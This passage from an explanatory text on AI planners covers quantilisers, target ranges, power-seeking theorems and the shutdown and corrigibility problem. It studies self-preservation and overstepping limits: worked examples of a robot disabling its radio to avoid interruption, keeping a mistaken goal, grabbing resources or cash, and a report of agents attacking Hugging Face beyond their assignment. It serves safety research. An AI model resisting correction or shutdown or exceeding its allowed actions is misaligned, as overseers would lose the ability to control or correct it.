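Learning from its own plans helped on only one task, so missing data can't be the whole explanation. Agrawal and colleagues think the gradient-based planner also gets stuck because small changes in the actions cause erratic changes in the score, which adversarial training smooths out. Adversarial training also needs no simulator, which is an advantage for robots, though the team has yet to test it on one.

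These methods make the predictions more reliable, but none can correct a goal that leaves out the vase. A designer who expects errors in the score can instead limit how hard the planner optimises it.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit in 2015. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with a program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *quantiliser*, starts from a *base distribution* $D$, such as the plans that people have used for similar tasks. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans that people might use.

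A quantiliser picks any given plan at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If $c(a)$ is a cost that the score leaves out and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser picks plan $a$. So its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost is.

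Suppose the robot has records of 10,000 trips driven by people, one of which ended in disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the planner picks one of the 100 best-scoring trips at random. Even if the disastrous trip is among them, the chance of picking it is only 1 in 100. A maximiser would always choose the disastrous trip if it had the best score.

*When to use quantilization*, a forum post, argues that human behaviour is a reasonable base because people may forget to mention a possible mistake when they specify the goal, but they shouldn't often make that mistake themselves. Another post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, singles out Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of the work. If one knows only the average cost under the base distribution, no other method gives a better guarantee. The post also suggests a simpler approximation, drawing $N$ plans from the base and taking the best.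 This multiplies the expected cost by at most $N$, so 100 draws give the same bound as $q = 0.01$.

The planners that Tian and colleagues tested also draw samples, but they start from random actions and move towards the best ones in each round. Even if each round made a plan at most ten times as likely, thirty rounds could make it $10^{30}$ times as likely, which is too large a factor to give a useful bound.

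Choosing one action at a time causes a similar problem. A separate quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ at each of six moves could multiply the harm by a million. Ranking complete policies avoids this, but there are usually too many to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for decisions over many steps in an environment with finitely many states.

#### Carey's experiments

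Carey tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately poor scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned. A maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, the quantilisers did better than a maximiser by the designer's real standard. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in the hopping game, but imitation did somewhat better than the quantilisers in the other two.

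The bound also requires that the missing part of the score can only lower a plan's value. If it can also raise the value, large benefits from some human actions may offset large harms from others, so the average looks harmless. A quantiliser might then select mostly the harmful actions. Carey proves that when the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

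#### Objections to quantilisers

A quantiliser with a large $q$ does little better than the people it copies, but lowering $q$ weakens the safety bound. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that lowering it is a poor trade for systems built on generative models. Setting $q = 0.01$ gives less selection than halving the list of candidates seven times, at up to 100 times the risk, and developers could get more ability from a larger model. A reply under the post says that quantilisers were never meant to make generative models safer. The better comparison is with a maximiser, and the bound favours the quantiliser there.

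The method also depends on a safe base distribution. To be 95% confident that the base risk is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 trips without a disaster. A planner that accepts any goal needs suitable examples for each goal, and if people have never driven to D, the best 1% of their trips won't get the robot there. A language model could supply plans for new goals, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that asking it to imitate very capable agents may produce the actions of deceptive ones. Building the method into a trained system is also difficult, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

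Porby adds that a quantiliser with human-like actions can still be dangerous if its target is wrong, and compares the result to a tireless human psychopath. People sometimes carry out terrible plans, and a wrong target ranks those plans highest. The bound on risk also applies to each run separately, so at a risk of 1 in 100 per run, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent runs is 63%.

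### Target ranges instead of maxima

*Aspiration-based designs* do not maximise the task score. The operator enters a range for some quantity at run time, such as 8 to 10 parcels an hour, and the planner looks for behaviour that falls within it. A predicted rate of 40 may come from an error in the model, but the planner has no reason to choose that plan because 40 is outside the range.

In the simplest version, the target is an expected total $e$, which could be any value in the range. For every state $s$, the planner calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, $V_{\min}(s)$ and $V_{\max}(s)$. If $e$ lies between them, it proceeds as follows:

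1. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals that could follow each available action.
2. It selects one or more actions, gives each a target within that action's limits, and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that make the targets average $e$.
3. After the action, it sets a new target for the remaining steps at the same relative position between the new limits. If the action's target was a fraction $\lambda$ of the way up, the new target in state $s'$ is

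$$e' = V_{\min}(s') + \lambda\,\big(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\big)$$

The new target plus the amount already gained, averaged over all the states that could follow, equals the action's target. We can then prove, by working backwards from the last step, that the expected total is exactly $e$. The proof requires an accurate world model and a target that is reachable at the start.

Many policies usually satisfy a given target, so the planner can use other criteria to choose among them, such as how much a plan changes the surroundings. Without such a criterion, meeting the target may not protect anything else. If the operator asks for trips that average 5 steps, the robot can alternate evenly between the 4-step and 6-step routes, which meets the target exactly but takes it through the gap on half of its trips. Other versions limit the whole distribution of results, which can rule out some mixtures,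 but the operator has to know which quantity to limit.

Ambitious targets also bring back the problem of overrated plans. If every plan has a true value of 0 and scores differ only by standard normal errors, a plan that scores 2.5 is overrated by 2.5, whether the planner picked it as the best of a hundred or the operator asked for a score of 2.5. An operator who asks for an ordinary score avoids most of this error but gives up any real improvement a longer search might have found. In 2024, researchers developing these designs were still testing prototypes in simple simulations and had reached no clear conclusions.

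## Whether planners seek power under most goals

The delivery robot needs a charged battery whether the operator sends it to B, C or D. A planner that accepts any goal may therefore take the same steps towards very different goals. Some researchers worry that, for a very capable planner, these shared steps would include taking power away from people.

The general idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers the rest.

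Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI has no ill will towards anyone, but it runs a powerful search and its score counts only the proof. Turner predicts that most possible formal goals would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world, and he has proved theorems that he thinks support this.

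### The Pac-Man example

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. The goal input is a utility function that assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, which it can do in six ways:

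| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Pac-Man goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, four favour survival and two favour death, because survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one. Turner and Tadepalli describe going right, the move that leads to survival, as seeking power because it keeps more options open.

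### The counting proof

The six rows make up the goal's *orbit*, which is the set of all goals one can get by rearranging which outcome has which value. If there are $d$ outcomes and $S_d$ is the set of all ways to permute them, the orbit of a goal $\theta$ is

$$\{\phi \cdot \theta \;:\; \phi \in S_d\}$$

Let $A$ be the set containing only death, let $B$ contain the cherry and the apple, and let $p(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the system picks an outcome in $B$ when its goal input is $\theta$. Turner and Tadepalli call the system *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ via $n$ permutations if, for every orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

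1. Each permutation turns every goal that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$.
2. The system accepts all the resulting goals as inputs.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same goal, even from different starting points.

In the Pac-Man case, $n$ is 2. The first permutation swaps the values of death and the cherry, which turns row 1 of the table into row 3 and row 2 into row 5. The second swaps the values of death and the apple, which turns row 1 into row 6 and row 2 into row 4.

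The proof generalises this count. If $k$ goals in an orbit favour $A$, each produces $n$ goals that favour $B$, and these $nk$ goals are all different. So every orbit satisfies

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}$$

Without ties, $B$ is the better choice for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, which is two thirds for Pac-Man. If one choice led to 500 outcomes and the other to one, the first would be better for at least 99.8% of the goals.

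To apply the theorem to the delivery robot, suppose its goal gives four different values to ending up at the bay, at B, at C and at D. Of the 24 ways to assign these values, 18 make the robot leave the bay. By this standard, a robot that sets off to deliver a parcel is seeking power.

### Planners that choose imperfectly

Turner and colleagues had proved a similar result for perfect planners in 2021. The newer theorem also covers imperfect ones, because it requires only that the system's choices follow its goal input in the right way. For Pac-Man's six goals, the counts are:

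| How the system chooses | Goals that favour survival | Goals that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with higher values exponentially more likely | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Even a system that seeks the worst outcome survives under most goals. A system that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A trained policy that ignores its goal input may not be retargetable either, but that wouldn't make it safe.

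The theorem also covers quantilisers, but only if their base distribution gives every option the same weight. It doesn't cover quantilisers built on human behaviour, because if people almost never choose some outcome, swapping its value with another's may not make the quantiliser choose it. This exclusion is a point in favour of such quantilisers.

A system also has to be competent enough to reach the outcomes in $B$. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner that cares only about the screen at step 1,000 leaves the room under most goals. DQN never learned to leave, so no change to the reward could make it leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is probably more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate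 that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable.

In those examples, someone changes the reward and retrains the system. A goal-agnostic planner is retargetable by design, and its goal can be changed in a moment without retraining. If retargetability makes systems seek power, these planners are the clearest case.

### What "most goals" means

"Most" refers to a count of permutations, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that anyone will enter a particular goal. For example, 18 of the 24 goals make the delivery robot leave its bay, but it will still stay there nine days out of ten if that is how often its operator tells it to. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

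The count also depends on what the goals are about. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless the first move is "down". If goals assign values to final outcomes, most of them favour "down", because a living player can reach more outcomes. If they assign values to the first move, most of them favour a move that kills the player, because four of the five possible moves do. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of retargetability less worrying, but also less useful.

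Developers can also restrict which goals the planner accepts. The theorem's second condition fails if the rearranged goals aren't valid inputs, so the theorem may not apply to a planner limited to a short list of approved errands. A planner that accepts any utility function lacks this protection because the rearranged goals are all valid inputs.

"Power" has a weak meaning here too. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions $R$:

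$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state. If Pac-Man stays in whichever outcome he reaches and all six goals are equally likely, death has a power of 5. Standing between the cherry and the apple has a power of about 8.3, because the better fruit is worth 10 under four goals and 5 under two. The difference measures only Pac-Man's own prospects, so it doesn't imply that anyone else has lost anything.

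### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

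Money, for example, would help almost anyone. Most people pursue some of it, but few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but most arguments support only the first. Even the first may need more work, since Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments require an account of what it means to promote a goal.

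Thorstad criticises the 2021 theorem in detail and expects many of his points to apply to its successors. One is that the theorem suggests only that agents will keep their options open and avoid being switched off. The claim that matters is that they will also gather resources at others' expense, which Turner and colleagues merely conjecture. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in the theorem's sense too, because it would want to be in a good position to save them.

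The 2021 paper represents being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad also proposes a fix, which is to replace this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, and counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

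The second option seems right for planners. Suppose an engineer redraws the delivery robot's map, splitting the bay from one square into 100. If each goal gives every square its own value, goals best met by staying in the bay then outnumber the others 100 to 3, even though the building hasn't changed. An operator who wants a parcel at B doesn't care which part of the bay the robot might otherwise have stood in, so redrawing the map makes no difference to real requests.

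Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He likewise expects that a reasonably well-trained intelligent agent wouldn't end up with shuffled values.

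This objection is strong against predictions about what training will produce, but anyone with access to a planner with a goal input can enter the shuffled goal, and the planner will pursue it. The risk therefore depends on which goals people enter, which developers can measure. They could record a large sample of requests, run the planner on each in a simulator, and count the plans that acquire more access or resources than the task needs. This would be more informative than counting permutations, but it could miss rare goals. If one request in a million led to a dangerous plan, a service that handled ten million requests a day would produce about ten such plans daily.

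### What follows from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what we could then predict. He assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. The values are independent of each other, and all have the same average and a symmetric spread around it. Each way the world could turn out includes the agent's own choices, so the agent can care about how it gets a result as well as about the result itself.

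In any single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices:

- towards acts that leave less to chance
- towards preserving its own desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this
- towards acts that allow more choices later

He finds no bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources as such.

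The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose the random values come from a bell curve. An act that is certain to lead to one world has an expected utility that varies as widely as that world's value. An act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability has the average of two random values, which varies only 71% as widely. In general, if $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$, the spread is proportional to

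$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, the act with the widest spread is the most likely to rank first and also the most likely to rank last. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with a third each if there were no bias.

A plan to gain power may allow more choices later, but it usually also leaves more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that the bias toward having more choices competes with the bias against leaving things to chance, and that he had no idea which was stronger. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, accepts part of his criticism. It agrees that knowing the direction of a bias without its size is enough to identify an incentive but not to make a prediction.

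However, Gallow's random desires don't resemble the goals people give planners. An operator who wants a parcel at B is about equally happy with millions of worlds that differ only in where the chairs stand. A PDDL goal also places no conditions on the route, so in this respect it is closer to the goals in Turner and Tadepalli's examples, which assign values to final outcomes, than to Gallow's desires.

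#### Tarsney's defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He defines power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly chosen utility function. He assumes that rearranging the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

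He then compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways:

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more, after some relabelling of outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
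| X extends Y's range in every direction after some relabelling of outcomes | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

A robot that already holds a master key can do everything it could do without one, and more, so the first row applies. But if it first has to fetch the key, it loses time and may miss a deadline it could otherwise have met. Tarsney recognises that most real choices involve trade-offs like this.

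He also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The better position depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
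|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the power to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the power to reach it. We need to know which kind of agent is more common to say which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

The prediction is much stronger when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This includes every possible lottery, so no position is better for any goal. Tarsney says that an agent with little power may run large risks for absolute power. As an illustration, suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and its current prospects are worth $u$. An attempt to gain absolute power fails with probability $p$ and then leads to the worst outcome, so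 it is worth $1 - p$. The agent makes the attempt if

$$p < 1 - u$$

The agent accepts any risk below 50% if its current prospects are worth 0.5, but only risks below 1% if they are worth 0.99. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better for agents with superhuman abilities than for agents with many rivals, none of whom can hope for near-absolute power. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza.

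### Planners with only one value

Thorstad's bank example depends on people having other values that compete with money, but a planner that scores plans only by the entered goal has no such values. Suppose an operator tells the robot to bring £1,000 to B, and its world model contains an unattended cash desk 2 steps away and a bank clerk 10 steps away. A planner that minimises steps will take the money from the cash desk, because honesty, like the vase, isn't part of its score.

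When a means would help achieve a goal, this kind of planner goes more directly to pursuing it than people do. If the means raises the score overall and the search finds it, the planner will use it.

Drawbacks can still keep a planner from seeking power. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. He warns against assuming that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence, since what counts as a drawback depends on its goals. A hand-written score lists the drawbacks, so we don't have to guess them.

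Catastrophic goal pursuit also requires a workable plan. The delivery robot's PDDL file describes only ten squares and their connections, so even the strongest search over that file couldn't produce a plan to seize the electricity grid. A planner that uses a language model or a broad learned world model doesn't have this limit.

Language-model planners get some values from training, so Thorstad's argument is more convincing for them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives. A PDDL planner with the same goal would have no values that rule out such a plan.

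But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a system behaves over a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Competing values may protect people from a planner built on a language model, but developers have to test how much. A planner whose score depends only on the entered goal has no competing values to provide that protection.

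### Bounded and open-ended goals

How much power a planner seeks also depends on how many resources its goal can use. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two may still come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects. Each goal covers everything that exists, so each person could always use more resources.

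By contrast, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its mind, develop technology or hoard resources, since all of these would delay the milk. Operators can set bounds of several kinds:

| Bound | Open-ended errand | Bounded errand | Plans that lose their appeal or break the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Keep B supplied for ever | Deliver this parcel by noon | Investments that pay off after noon |
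| Place | Deliver wherever there is demand | Stay inside this building | Expanding into other buildings |
| Resources | Use whatever helps | Use one battery charge and your own key card | Collecting batteries and other people's cards |

A narrow goal can still be unbounded. Minsky's AI needs only one proof, but it tries to make success as likely as possible, and another computer might always help a little. A delivery robot would have the same problem if its score were just the probability that the parcel is at B when the day ends. After delivering the parcel, it might guard it, then block the corridor, then recruit a second robot, each time to raise that probability slightly.

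A penalty for effort gives the planner a reason to stop. Suppose the score is 100 times the probability of success, minus 1 for each step. If standing guard takes 50 steps and raises the probability from 99% to 99.9%, it gains 0.9 points and loses 50, so the robot leaves. However, the penalty has to cover everything the robot could use. If it counts only the robot's own steps, a second robot's work carries no penalty, and recruiting that robot can still raise the score.

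Agents with bounded goals also tend to have less to gain from power. By the calculation above, a robot that already has a 99% chance of delivering the parcel should try to gain absolute power only if the attempt has less than a 1% risk of failure. This holds only while the robot can achieve its goal in the ordinary way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had narrow tasks too, but many of those tasks were impossible. An agent that expects to fail has little to lose by trying something risky, so developers should make it acceptable for agents to report failure.

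Tighter bounds can also increase other kinds of harm. If the operator limits the delivery robot to 5 steps, it has no reason to stockpile batteries, but it also doesn't have time to go round the vase. It has to go through the gap, and it breaks the vase.

Some people will also want open-ended results, such as a company that keeps growing. They could give the planner a series of bounded tasks, checking each result before choosing the next. But if they let the planner choose the tasks to save time, the goal guiding those choices is open-ended again.

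## Changing or withdrawing a goal during a run

An operator who gives a planner one bounded task at a time sometimes needs to stop or replace a task. Between runs, the operator can just type a new goal. During a run, however, the planner is still comparing plans by the old goal. If its world model includes the off switch or the goal input, the planner can predict that someone may use them and plan to prevent it.

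### When preventing an interruption scores best

Suppose the delivery robot is starting a ten-step trip to B, and there is a 0.3 chance that the operator will radio it to go to C instead. Under the score for B, a completed trip is worth 1 and an interrupted trip is worth 0. Switching off the radio first lowers the score by 0.1.

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Switch off the radio, then go to B | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
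| Leave the radio on and go to B | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

The search picks the first plan, although nobody told the robot to protect its goal. In general, if the chance of interruption is $p$ and preventing it subtracts $c$ from the plan's score, the plan with prevention scores higher whenever $c < p$. The robot would therefore leave the radio on if prevention subtracted more than 0.3.

A planner whose model doesn't include interruptions predicts that both plans reach B, scores them 0.9 and 1, and leaves the radio on. But a model can include the effects of interruptions without including the radio. Robinson's planner, for example, only counts where each action led. If the operator often redirected the robot outside the office, the planner would predict from its counts that this corridor seldom leads to B, and it might choose another route.

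The robot's choice also depends on how many steps are left. If the chance of interruption is the same at every step, it is about 3.5% per step. The total chance over three steps is just over 10%, which makes switching off the radio barely worthwhile, but over two steps it is only 7%, so the robot leaves the radio alone.

Engineers can make an off switch hard to disable, but a capable planner may find an easier way around it that the engineers didn't guard against, such as persuading the operator not to use it. *The Veto Variable* argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare doesn't rule this out, because making people less likely to use an override needn't harm anyone. The argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and expect no benefit from being corrected.

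### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent that can edit its own code faces a similar choice. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model this by giving each action two parts, an effect on the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use next. Suppose the robot could change its own goal from B to C. The result depends on how it scores the change:

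| How the robot scores the future | Keep B | Change to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its current goal, predicting that it would then go to C | 1 | 0 | It keeps B |
| By whichever goal it will have later | 1 | 1 | It has no reason to keep B, and would prefer an easier goal |
| By its current goal, without predicting that its behaviour would change | 1 | 1 | It may change its goal by accident |

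Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second row with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program uses the bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it has no reason to play chess.

The first row follows from what "best" means. Let $\pi_u$ be the best policy for utility function $u$, and let $V_u$ measure how well a policy does by $u$. Then for any other utility function $u'$,

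$$V_u(\pi_{u'}) \le V_u(\pi_u)$$

A future self that pursues $u'$ can't score higher on $u$ than one that pursues $u$. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain won't change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that essentially every optimal policy of an agent in the first row leaves its goal unchanged.

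They call self-modification harmless for such an agent, because it won't swap its goal for a trivial one. But if the operator entered B by mistake, the same inequality gives the agent a reason to prevent the correction to C, because that change scores 0 under the current goal whoever makes it.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

A system is *corrigible* if it lets its operators stop it or change its goal and doesn't work against them. Nate Soares and colleagues set out conditions for this in 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them as five:

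1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is meant to satisfy the second and third conditions. If the operator interrupts the robot, the method adds to its score the amount it would have expected to score without the interruption. If that addition is 1, leaving the radio on scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is more than the 0.9 for switching it off.

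The robot's reward for being interrupted has to be set accurately. If it is 0.5, leaving the radio on scores 0.85, so the robot switches it off. If it is 1.2, the robot does best by provoking the operator into interrupting it. If it is exactly 1, the robot is indifferent to whether the message arrives, so it has no reason to repair a broken radio. Disabling the radio also scores as well as leaving it on, if the act of disabling it carries no penalty. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't make the agent honest or make the agents it builds corrigible.

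Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions in every environment that has an off action earning 0 forever, catastrophic states that earn a positive reward, and an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a much larger constant. The proof concerns agents that maximise whatever reward they will later receive, as in the second row of the table above. It doesn't directly cover a planner that judges the future by its current goal, though such a planner has its own reason to resist having that goal changed or withdrawn.

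His alternative uses five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Each is weighted heavily enough to outweigh those below it. For example, deference might score 1 if the robot waits for approval and −1 if it doesn't, with a weight of 10, while the task score ranges from −1 to 1, with a weight of 1. Acting without approval would then lose the robot 20 points and gain it at most 2 on the task.

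Nayebi proves that in a one-step game this design satisfies every condition except the fourth, which needs more steps, and that small errors in learning the scores cause only a small probability of failure. He extends the guarantee to longer runs and to agents that build other agents. The drawback is that in the one-step game the robot waits for approval whenever it can. He also proves that no program can decide in every case whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the conditions, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

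### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to value its human operator's decision. The robot tries to maximise what the operator wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the operator to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks that the direct route is worth 6 to the operator with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, because the operator may care about the vase. An operator who knows which is true allows only the good case:

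| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the route at once | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the route and wait | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 |

If $U$ is the action's value to the human, the gain from waiting over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

In this example, the gain from waiting is the smaller of 4.2 and 3, which is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

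The interruption calculation gave a different result because it treated the operator's message as a chance event, equally likely whether or not the trip was a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that models the human this way never gains by waiting.

The result also depends on how often the operator errs. If the operator errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth $4.2 - 7.2e$, which beats acting at once as long as $e$ is below 42%. If the robot is 99% sure that the route is good, it should wait only if $e$ is below 1.7%, and if it is certain, only if the operator never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases. They agree, for example, that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding in it.

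*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Nayebi describes later work by Garber and colleagues, which showed that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the robot less inclined to wait.

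Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, conclude that an AI must be uncertain about the human's utility if it is to leave its off switch enabled. This applies to systems that try to maximise the human's utility. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which generalises the off-switch game to many steps, an agent without this uncertainty can learn to ask for oversight because of how its rewards are set up.

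Most of the planners described so far treat the entered goal as exact, which leaves no uncertainty about the intended goal. To benefit from the off-switch result, a planner would have to treat the entered goal as evidence about the intended one, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea-making robot does. It would also have to treat an interruption as further evidence.

### Short episodes and indifference to length

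Designers can also divide a run into short episodes and score each one separately. If the robot's ten-step trip becomes five episodes of two steps, the chance of interruption in each is about 7%, so giving up 0.1 of the score to prevent it isn't worthwhile. Switching off the radio would also protect later episodes, but the current episode's score doesn't count them. A method that lowered the score by only 0.05 would still be worthwhile.

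This protection disappears if the score for an episode includes an estimate of what follows, as it does in planners with a learned value function. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent that looks only one step ahead but scores that step by its long-term value makes the same choices as the original agent, including those that protect its goal. Designers can avoid this problem by leaving out the estimate, but then the planner can't plan beyond one episode.

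Elliott Thornley proposes making agents indifferent to how long they run. His proposal responds to a theorem of his own, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the off switch, apart from the effects of doing so. If such an agent prefers what it expects when running to what it expects when shut down, it will reliably try to prevent shutdown.

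Thorstad replies that the theorem ignores how a request to stop affects the agent. When a person asks an agent to stop, the agent learns that carrying on may lead to a disaster, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it obeys. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The objection is fair for agents with some concern for people, but it hardly applies to a planner that scores plans only by "parcel at B", because neither the operator's wishes nor the disaster affects its score.

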